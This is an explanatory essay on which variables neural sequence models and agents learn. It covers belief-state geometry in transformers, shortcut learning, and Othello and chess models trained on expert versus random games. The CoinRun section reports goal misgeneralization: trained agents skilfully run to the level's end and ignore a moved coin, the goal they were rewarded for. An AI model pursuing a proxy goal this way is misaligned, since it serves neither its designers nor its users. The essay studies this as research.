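A sequence model has to predict every future token, so a variable that doesn't help predict the next token may still be needed to predict later ones. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, puts two histories in the same predictive state, or causal state, if each possible future has the same probability after either history. A summary of the history must distinguish between these states to predict the whole future as well as the full history does. The compression and distinction tests of Vafa and colleagues group histories in a similar way, but they compare only which continuations are legal, regardless of probability.

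Despite their name, causal states are not causal in the sense of *Breaking Habits*. The futures they predict include the source's own choices, so a change of policy can change the states. If a log of the simplified maze starts with the cue and then records only the moves, the random walker's predictive states don't include the cue, because the moves don't depend on it. If the log also records the reward at the end, the predictive states have to include the cue until the walker turns at the junction, even though neither the lane nor the turn depends on the cue. After the turn, the states only have to include whether the goal matches the cue, so "green, up" and "purple, down" lead to the same state.

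Often the history leaves some doubt about the hidden state of the process. The best summary is then a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything observed so far. Let *T*⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token *x* the new belief is

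η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a process that repeats "0, 1, random bit" forever, an observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. The 1 cannot be the random bit, because the token before the random bit is always 1. An observer who instead sees 1 and then 0 knows only that the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers therefore give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next token, but the first is sure that the token after it will be 0, while the second gives 1 a probability of three quarters. A model that merged the two histories would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less well, unless it could look at the history again.

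### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden processes of this kind and looked for the belief states in their activations. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs showed the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the outputs all fell in the middle of the triangle.

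Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its beliefs and next-token probabilities determine each other. A second process separates them. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. In the trained transformer, distances between representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So next-token training had produced distinctions that matter only for later tokens. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

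These experiments show that beliefs are decodable, but the paper doesn't test whether the model uses them. Two follow-ups from late 2026 add interventions. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them designed for the study. With no further training, the models came to predict the letters well, and linear probes could read the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions moved toward what the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief had no such effect.

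That is good evidence that the distribution of a sequence can determine which variables a large model tracks, even when the sequence is only in its prompt. But the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well. The paper also acknowledges that the edits may have worked only through next-token probabilities, which are a linear function of the belief. The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for groups of features with the right shape and reported one group for which both prediction and intervention supported a belief-state reading.

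The other follow-up is closer to recorded behavior. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint record of two agents, each of which reacts to the other's last action. One of the two could instead be an environment. If an observer's beliefs about the two start out independent, they remain independent given the record. A model can therefore keep one belief about each agent rather than a probability for every combination of their hidden states. If each agent has three hidden states and the one that moves second has three possible actions, this reduces the dimensions needed from 26 to 10.

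The transformers kept separate beliefs, which linear probes could read almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing the belief about one agent changed the predictions accordingly, closing about 98 percent of the gap between no effect and the ideal effect. Not every process tested could be steered this way, and merging distinct actions into one symbol could break the separation. Still, the result suggests that a model of an agent in a world can represent the two separately without being given labels that distinguish them.

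A model can also lack information that its data make necessary for part of its training, particularly if a simpler representation predicts nearly as well. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking the five processes separately takes 10. The transformers settled at about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which made the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so that separate tracking lost information. The models still went to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to recover the lost information.

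Shai and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that each position in chess or Othello determines the distribution of future moves, so the belief states should correspond to board positions. This is true when the players move at random or all follow the same rule. If the players vary in skill, the predictive state also includes what earlier moves reveal about the source, as with a mixed taxi log. They also note that a model of many users' text would have to infer which user wrote the text. If all players avoid certain moves, some details of the board may never affect later moves, and the predictive state can omit them.

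None of this theory covers histories that the training source never produces. Predictive states and conditional mutual information are properties of the training distribution, so they do not determine what a model will do in the wrong lane if it has only seen experts in the correct lane. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes the same point about predictive states, noting that an analysis of the ideal learner does not predict whether or how a trained model will generalize to sequences it has not seen.

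### Storing a variable or recomputing it

When the data make a variable necessary, the kind of network determines when that variable has to be present. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size state, so it loses anything it leaves out of that state. A transformer can consult earlier tokens again at each step. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes recurrent networks as filtering information when it arrives, while transformers often postpone the selection until they need the information.

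*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to a tiny T-Maze. The training data consist of two equally common sequences, ACA and BCB. The first letter is the cue, C is the corridor, and the last letter has to match the first. The letter after the cue is always C, so a transformer can have the same final-layer output after A as after B. At C, it can attend to the first letter and predict the third correctly. It can therefore reach the lowest possible loss even though its final-layer output after the first letter does not contain the cue. A recurrent network whose state was the same after A and B could predict the last letter only at chance, which would add one bit to its loss on each sequence.

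Hu and colleagues use this example to prove that a transformer can predict the next token perfectly without having a belief state in the vector from which it makes its prediction. The experiments on belief geometry are consistent with this, since they found belief states in particular trained networks, sometimes spread over several layers. In the tiny maze, the lower layers at the first position still contain the letter itself.

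Changing the training objective can remove the transformer's freedom to leave relevant information out of its final-layer vector. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train the network so that this vector, together with the next token, also predicts the next final-layer vector. They prove that if the network predicts both the next token and the next vector perfectly, the vector is a belief state. The vector predicts the next token, and the two together predict the next vector. These steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence, so the first vector must contain everything relevant to the future. In the ACA example, the vectors after A and B would then have to differ, even though the training trajectories are the same as before.

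A recurrent network that has to store a variable must compress each input before it is clear what the input will be needed for. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) found that letting the network return to selected earlier tokens substantially reduced the size of the state it needed. Needing to store a variable also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to do so. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), Mamba, a newer recurrent design, tracked beliefs about a hidden process roughly as well as a transformer did, while the LSTM, an older design, failed. The paper attributes the difference to Mamba's ability to select what to update based on the input.

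Recomputing also has limits. A state that changes with every move is harder to recompute than a fixed cue is to look up, because each update may depend on the result of the one before. Mozer and colleagues explain that in a transformer, each such result is in a deeper layer than the last, so the network eventually runs out of layers. Some problems have shortcuts that combine many updates at once, so the number of layers need grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. But the proof that these shortcuts exist does not show that training will find them.

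Where to look for a variable depends on whether the model stores it or recomputes it. Othello-GPT needs the board for every prediction, so a probe should be able to find it at every move. In the T-Maze, a transformer may need the cue only at the junction. A probe halfway along the corridor could then fail to find the cue, even though the model will use it a few steps later.

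## Which of two equally predictive variables a model learns

If two variables carry the same information about the target, a model that has learned one can't improve its predictions by learning the other. For example, an agent on its usual path in the Frozen T-Maze could rely on either the signal or its own location. The training loss is the same either way, so which variable the model learns depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the way the variables appear in the data. This starts to affect performance when the variables no longer carry the same information, which may not happen until after training.

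### Two features and one label

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes the smallest case of this kind. Each example has two binary features, *C* and *S* (say, color and shape), and a label *Y*. In half of the training examples all three are 0, and in the other half all three are 1. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly, so I(*Y*; *S* | *C*) and I(*Y*; *C* | *S*) are both zero.

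The training data determine the output when the features agree, but not when they differ. Four rules therefore fit the data perfectly:

| Rule | *C* = 0, *S* = 0 | *C* = 0, *S* = 1 | *C* = 1, *S* = 0 | *C* = 1, *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow *C* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow *S* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two variables predict the label equally well, which one a neural network learns is not random. Pagliardini and colleagues colored images of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own color. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images got only 12.3 percent right when tested on randomly colored digits, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing, so it must have relied almost entirely on color.

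To obtain the other rule, they train a second model that has to fit the training data and also disagree with the first model on unlabeled examples. For each unlabeled example, the second model pays a penalty of

−log(*p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities for each label. Suppose the first model follows *C*. If *C* = 0 and *S* = 1, then *p*₁(0) = 1 and the penalty is −log *p*₂(1), which is lowest when the second model outputs 1. If *C* = 1 and *S* = 0, it is lowest when the second model outputs 0. The second model therefore follows *S*, as Theorem 3.1 in the paper states. On the colored digits, the better of the two models reached 90.2 percent. The method needs examples in which the features differ, but nobody has to label them. Someone does still have to decide which of the two models is the right one.

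Labeled counterexamples determine more directly which feature the model learns. If the features differ in a fraction ε of the training examples and the label always follows *S*, a model that uses *S* can reach zero loss, while a model that uses only *C* has a loss of at least H(ε), or 0.14 bits when ε is 2 percent.

### Ease of extraction

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen found that probing an untrained network can partly predict which of two equally predictive properties it will represent more strongly after training. They made images of objects with various shapes, textures and colors, and trained linear probes to decode each property from the activations of untrained networks. Color was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training,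 color was much more decodable than shape, and shape much more decodable than texture, in both of the architectures they tried. The less decodable property of the pair was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A model can also rely on an easy variable over a more predictive one. In another experiment, the input was a string of 32 bits. A hard feature, which the network could compute only by combining bits nonlinearly, matched the label 90 percent of the time, but the network relied more on an easy feature that matched it only 80 percent of the time. A predictor using only the hard feature could have reached a loss of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for one using only the easy feature. The training set had only 256 examples, which is few for learning a nonlinear rule, and more data might have changed the result.

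Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label, its predictivity, from how easily a network can extract it, its availability. They generated inputs of the form

*x* = α_c *w*_c *z*_c + α_s *w*_s *z*_s,

where *z*_c is a "core" feature whose sign matches the label 90 percent of the time and *z*_s is a "shortcut". The vectors *w* are random directions, and a larger α makes a feature more prominent in the input without making it more informative. For each trained network, they measured how much more it relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would.

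When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the prominent one. If the difference in prominence was large enough, they preferred the more prominent feature even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. A standard image network also favored the larger object in images of a circle and a square whose colors encoded the two features. The paper also proves, using several simplifying approximations, that wide two-layer networks have this bias with ReLU units but not when they are linear.

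Predictiveness alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn. A model is less likely to learn a variable it has to compute from many turns, such as a taxi's position, than an equally predictive one it can read from the last token or two.

### Order of learning and frequency

A feature that a network learns early can remove most of the training signal for other features that predict the same label. With log loss and two possible labels, the gradient at the model's output is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the predicted probability of label 1 and *y* is the actual label. If the network starts at *p* = 0.5, this gradient has a magnitude of 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the probability of the correct label to 0.99, the magnitude is 0.01, so the signal for learning a second feature from the same examples is fifty times weaker.

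The competition disappears if the task requires both features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) therefore gave each feature its own output. One output copied a single input bit, and another indicated whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

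Frequency had a similar effect. A feature present in 10 percent of the examples accounted for less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in 50 percent, although the networks computed both without error. There were exceptions to the general pattern. In one image task, networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past a layer) represented shape more strongly than color, even though they learned color faster.

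A network can rely heavily on a variable that leaves only a weak trace in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about either feature by editing the activations along that feature's direction, and the hard feature needed the smaller edit. This complicates comparisons between models trained on different trajectories. For example, if a situation is rarer in expert games than in random ones, a model trained on expert games may represent it more faintly and still handle it just as well.

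### CoinRun

The standard example in reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the far left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Because the coin is always at the right end, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level.

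Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

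An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

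Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels for each one. A share of only 2 percent greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin in the test levels, and larger shares reduced it further. This large an effect from 2 percent is surprising, because an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2 percent of its training reward at that share. But levels with randomly placed coins probably take up more than 2 percent of the agent's experience, because a level ends when the agent gets the coin, and an agent that runs past it stays there until it dies or time runs out.

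Results were less encouraging in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and later in a larger region around that corner. The agent got better at mazes with randomly placed cheese as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed to separate two variables evidently depends on the task.

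Which variable a model learns also depends on its training target. These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, but the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic were trained on the same trajectories, but the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall".

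The equally predictive variables don't have to be ones that a person would name, either. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. This apparent preference for color over shape may reflect which color channel the agent uses to detect its goal. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that uses the green channel will respond to the gem and not to the red line, whereas one that uses the red channel may respond to both. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice between the gem and the red line. It concluded that apparent preferences for shape came from an arbitrary choice of color channel, which could vary with the random seed.

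### Whether the agent represents the coin

An agent that runs past the coin may have no representation of it, or may have one that doesn't affect its actions. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) argues for the first possibility. The researchers paired an ordinary CoinRun agent with an expert agent that had trained on moved coins. A third network, the helper, decided at each step which of the two would act, and choosing the expert counted as asking for help. The researchers trained two helpers on the test levels, one that received the raw image and one that received the ordinary agent's internal features.

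| Input to the helper | Asks for help, coin present | Asks for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper called on the expert only when there was a coin. The second tended to do so near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture whether there is a coin. They also found that the agent's uncertainty about what to do rose mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been, and seldom at a misplaced coin.

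The helper's behavior is weak evidence for that conclusion. Its training rewarded getting the coin, not reporting whether there was one, and asking for help near ledges worked very well. Both helpers outperformed the expert. So the second helper may have ignored information about the coin for the same reason the agent did, because another variable was good enough.

The two rates also differ by more than a factor of two, so something in the features must vary with the coin's presence. Ledges don't obviously explain why the rates differ in this direction. Trinh and colleagues note that coins were often on ledges, which should make requests near ledges more common when a coin is present, not less. Other differences between the scenes could be responsible, so the rates do not prove that the features represent the coin either.

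Evidence from other CoinRun agents is mixed. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin and found that the coin had no discernible effect. But their agents missed moved coins somewhat less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found a direction in the middle of a CoinRun agent's network that responded strongly to coins. That agent also runs past coins that aren't at the end of the level. Its critic once briefly raised its estimate of success from 95 to 98 percent because of a yellow-brown shape next to a wall. The direction may therefore represent "coin by a wall" more than coins in general.

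A linear probe could test the claim directly by predicting the coin's presence from each layer's activations on levels where the coin has been moved. The probe would have to outperform a baseline that uses only ledges and other scenery. Until then, the safer reading is that the agent does not represent the coin in a form that its later computations readily use.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the network formed interpretable features because CoinRun's game levels were varied. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The game has few visual patterns and simple dynamics, and the researchers found little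 they could interpret at those levels.

The network's behavior depended on some of these detectors. Removing the buzzsaw direction from its weights raised the share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other failures hardly changed.

To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each value. Two researchers then rated the main features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages over agents and raters.

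| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99 percent of its own training levels, so training success did not reveal these differences. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained, using irrelevant background objects. This resembles the clock in *Bad Habits*, which became useful only because the agent always made the same moves.

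The ratings are rough, ranging from under 4 to over 52 percent for 100 levels. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven". Later evidence from image recognition offers little support, since bigger networks and datasets have not made features easier for people to interpret. That evidence doesn't test the hypothesis directly, though, because a bigger dataset need not be more diverse at the relevant level, and the networks changed too.

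The moved coins are a more useful test of goals. Langosco and colleagues trained on highly varied levels, which produced robust skills but did not separate the coin from the right end of the level. A small number of levels with the coin elsewhere did much more to separate them. Thousands of new layouts increase coverage, but two variables remain equally predictive unless they differ in some of those layouts.

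### Do large models converge anyway?

These choices may matter less as models grow. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks increasingly represent the world in similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. One argument for it is that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations are adequate for all of them. If that is right, convergence should depend on whether the training data contain cases that distinguish between representations that otherwise work equally well. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect an agent that has only seen coins at the right end to converge with one that has seen them elsewhere.

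Measures of similarity between networks can also hide differences in which variables they learn. One common method measures how different a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second network, and correlates the two sets of differences. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar, by this measure, to one trained on the easy feature alone. Two networks may therefore score high because they share a few easy variables that nearly every network learns, even when only one of them represents a harder variable.

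The same measure averaged 0.62 for pairs of networks trained to classify shape and 0.41 for pairs trained to classify texture, the harder task. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. Networks trained on different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network.

These networks were small, so results from them cannot refute a claim about large ones. The same is true of the Manhattan models, which differed greatly in how well a probe could read the taxi's position even though they all learned from routes through the same city. A convincing case for convergence would still require measuring the harder variables separately, because an overall score can be high without them.

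## Skilled play and random play in board games

The Manhattan model trained on random walks encoded the taxi's position far better than the models trained on efficient routes. Results from Othello seem to support the broader claim that models learn a game's rules better from random play than from expert play. Balogh and Jelasity cite those results as their reason for training some of their chess models on random games, but in several of their tests, the models trained on human games broke the rules less often. Which models did better depended on the number of training games, the positions used for testing and what counted as a mistake.

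### Championship and random Othello

Li and colleagues trained the same network on two kinds of Othello game. One model trained on four fifths of a collection of 140,526 championship games. The other trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, nearly 180 times as many. Vafa and colleagues later ran their compression and distinction tests on both models.

| Measure | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
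|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that are illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares a nonlinear probe gets wrong, best layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The championship model clearly learned a good deal about the board, but the random-play model did better on every measure.

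Vafa and colleagues also had each model play whole games while they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Without replacements, both models finished every game legally. When they replaced 1 percent of moves at random, the championship model finished 66 percent of its games legally and the random-play model 99 percent. At 10 percent, the figures were 5 and 97 percent.

The result for 1 percent understates the effect of replacing moves, because a game has about 60 moves and 55 percent of games (0.99⁶⁰) would contain no replacement. Roughly three quarters of the other games must have failed, most of them after a single unexpected move. The championship model's perfect record without replacements evidently depended on choosing the moves of both sides.

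The compression score of 0.00 probably exaggerates the difference. The test samples 30 continuations after one of two histories, and the pair fails if the model gives any move in them a probability below 1 percent after the other history. A model of championship play gives many more moves a probability near this threshold than a model of random play does, so small changes are more likely to push one below it. Most of the tested boards come from openings, so 30 continuations contain about 1,500 moves. If one sampled move in a thousand fell below the threshold, independently of the others, only 22 percent of pairs would pass. The replacement experiment is better evidence because it has no such threshold.

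Both experiments also tested the championship model on unfamiliar positions. Vafa and colleagues took the boards for their compression and distinction tests from random games, and a random replacement is often a move that no champion would play. These are reasonable ways to find out whether a model has learned the rules in general, but they don't show how well it has learned them for the positions that champions reach.

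### Illegal moves and bad moves

One explanation for the championship model's poor scores is that records of skilled play do not distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and champions play only two of them, equally often. A model reaches the lowest possible loss, one bit, by giving each of these two moves a probability of one half and every other square zero, whether or not a move there is legal. If the players instead choose among the legal moves at random, the lowest possible loss is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a model reaches it only by giving each of the ten legal moves a probability of one tenth.

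The problem lowers distinction recall, but it doesn't explain the illegal top predictions. Champions always play legal moves, so a perfect model of their play would never rank an illegal move first. The 5.17 percent of top predictions that are illegal therefore show a real failure to learn.

A second explanation is that predicting legal moves almost forces a model to track the board. In Othello, whether a player may play on a square depends on the colors along as many as eight lines, so the list of legal moves reveals much of the position, though not all of it. For example, if a row contains "empty, white, white, black", Black may play on the empty square, and could still do so if the second white disc were black. But that disc also lies on a column and two diagonals, where its color may decide whether a later move is legal. A model that correctly predicts the legal moves after every possible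 continuation must distinguish the two boards if any continuation leads to different legal moves.

What a model learns from random play depends on the game. In cumulative Connect-4 with very tall columns, it would learn almost nothing about the board until late in the game.

Predicting expert moves perfectly should also require a detailed representation of the board, because a champion's choice depends on far more of the position than legality does. But a network may find that representation harder to learn from expert games than from random ones. To predict random games, a model needs only the short rule that determines the legal moves in every position, and it can use that rule at every turn. A champion's choice follows no rule that short, and a model can guess many championship moves from familiar openings without working out the colors of the pieces.

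### Equal numbers of Othello games

The third explanation is that the championship set was much smaller. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on both kinds of game, with training sets of several sizes. For each family, they trained one version from scratch and one that had already been trained on ordinary text. The full sets contained 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 random ones. They held back 20,000 games of each kind for validation and testing.

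The table gives the range of illegal top predictions across the 14 models.

| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16.8–54.0% | 33.8–77.2% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–19.7% | 23.7–41.5% |
| About 113,000 (full championship set) | 3.3–13.7% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–45.0% |
| 2 million | – | 7.6–16.6% |
| About 23.8 million (full random set) | – | under 0.1% |

With the full sets, training on random games gives much lower error rates than training on championship games, as Li and colleagues also found. With 20,000 games of each kind, however, all 14 models made fewer illegal predictions after training on championship games. Every model also had a higher error rate after training on two million random games than after training on the full championship set. Championship games taught these models more per game, but a program can generate as many random games as anyone wants.

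Yuan and Søgaard tested each model only on the kind of game it was trained on. Championship games share openings and favor a few moves per position, which makes it easier to name one legal move. A model trained on 20,000 championship games might do badly on random boards. The individual figures are also noisy. For example, the pretrained Flan-T5's error rate on random games rose from 25.4 to 45.0 percent when its training set grew from 20,000 to 200,000 games.

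Yuan and Søgaard also had the models generate two moves in a row. This is a slightly harder test of whether a model can continue a game, because the second move follows a move the model generated instead of one from a recorded game. Models trained on the full championship set had error rates of 21.9 to 37.2 percent, compared with 2.8 to 6.2 percent for models trained on the full random set.

The paper's main argument that the models learned the board is that different models' final-layer activations are similar after a linear mapping. When the mapping used matched positions, the average similarity across seven pairs was about 82 percent for both skilled and random play. But these models were trained on 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random play predicted an illegal move at least 23.7 percent of the time. Two models can evidently have similar activations while both are still wrong about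 many legal moves.

### Twenty-four chess models

Balogh and Jelasity compared the two sources in chess on a much larger scale. They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games from a collection called Millionbase, 8 million games in which the superhuman engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess, a public chess website where not all players are experts.

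Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. This affects random play far more than human play. The random games in *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark covered below, last 328 moves on average, while those Balogh and Jelasity kept average only 97. Their random data are therefore heavily filtered toward games that happened to end early.

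The first of the four objectives is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the distribution objective, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all the pieces it could move, and then over all the squares the chosen piece could reach. The other two add a linear board probe to each of these and train it together with the network.

After training, the model plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. Each game starts from a ten-move opening in the model's own training data. The model fails if it makes an illegal move or announces the end of a game that isn't over. It faces five opponents, all of which make only legal moves:

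- The illegal-move opponent looks for the move after which the model is most confident in an illegal reply.
- The board-error opponent looks for the move that most increases the error of the board probe.
- The detour opponent plays the legal move that the model considers least likely.
- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent plays the legal move that the model considers most likely.

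On ordinary test games, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time, and the one trained on 16 million human games did so 99.85 percent of the time. Against the illegal-move opponent, the random-play model failed in 97.2 percent of games and the human-game model in about 39 percent.

The random opponent produced an even larger gap, with failure rates of 67.3 and 10.7 percent. But the games differed in length, so the models had different numbers of chances to fail. The last column of the table shows the average length divided by the failure rate.

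| Training games (next-token objective) | Games failed | Average length in moves | Moves per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 79.0 | 83 |
| 500,000 human (Millionbase) | 82.3% | 65.4 | 79 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 106.5 | 158 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 51.8 | 348 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 10.7% | 50.4 | 471 |

Adjusting for game length eliminates the advantage of human play with 500,000 games and reduces it from a factor of about six to a factor of three in the largest sets. The shorter games are probably due to skill, since a model that imitates competent players can checkmate a random opponent fairly quickly.

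Separating the failures by type narrows the gap further, because much of the apparent difference in rule knowledge comes from false endings and overlong games. In the paper's breakdown, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 9.3 percent of games and wrongly announced the end in 16.4 percent. These add up to 25.7 percent, not 67.3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The shortfall is largest for models whose games tend to run past 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Many of the models suddenly become unreliable at that length, so the missing failures probably happened there. The human-game model made an illegal move in 4.9 percent of games. Both models therefore made roughly one classified illegal move per 1,000 moves played.

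Against the cooperative opponent, the human-game model had a failure rate of 28.7 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for the random-play model. Most of its failures were false endings. About 70 percent of the Lichess games ended before the rules required it, usually right after a serious mistake, and the model seems to have learned this pattern.

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with 24 models that used a different architecture, LLaMA, and got the same ranking against the random opponent. The failure rate was 70.3 percent after training on 10 million random games and 22.9 percent after training on 16 million human games.

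### Random openings

A model that imitates good play tends to steer toward positions like those in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity tested how much the human-game model depended on this by starting its games with random legal moves.

| Opening | Illegal-move opponent | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | about 39% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
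| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had not learned the rules in an abstract form, which seems right, but random games would not necessarily have taught it more. Even after 60 random moves, its failure rates are below those of the model trained on 10 million random games, which were 97.2 and 67.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the random-play model started after only ten moves and had more of the game left to play. Balogh and Jelasity did not report results for that model with 60-move openings.

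### Showing the model every legal move

The distribution objective tests the argument about illegal and bad moves fairly directly. It keeps the same human games but adds legal moves nobody played to the training target. If the confusion between illegal and bad moves matters, the new target should help models trained on human games and do little for those trained on random ones.

On ordinary test games, training on the 16 million human games with the distribution objective instead of next-token prediction cut illegal moves from 0.15 to 0.02 percent. With the 10 million random games, the rate was 0.14 percent for next-token prediction and 0.15 percent for the distribution objective. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the legal moves with all the moves to which each model gave a probability of at least 1 percent. By this measure, next-token models trained on random games matched the rules better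 than those trained on other games, and the distribution objective greatly improved the models trained on other games.

Against the five opponents, however, the paper reports higher failure rates under the distribution objective in nearly every comparison, even though its text says the objective improved soundness. Against the random opponent, the rate rose from 67.3 to 87.4 percent for the 10 million random games, and from 10.7 to 91.4 percent for the 16 million human games.

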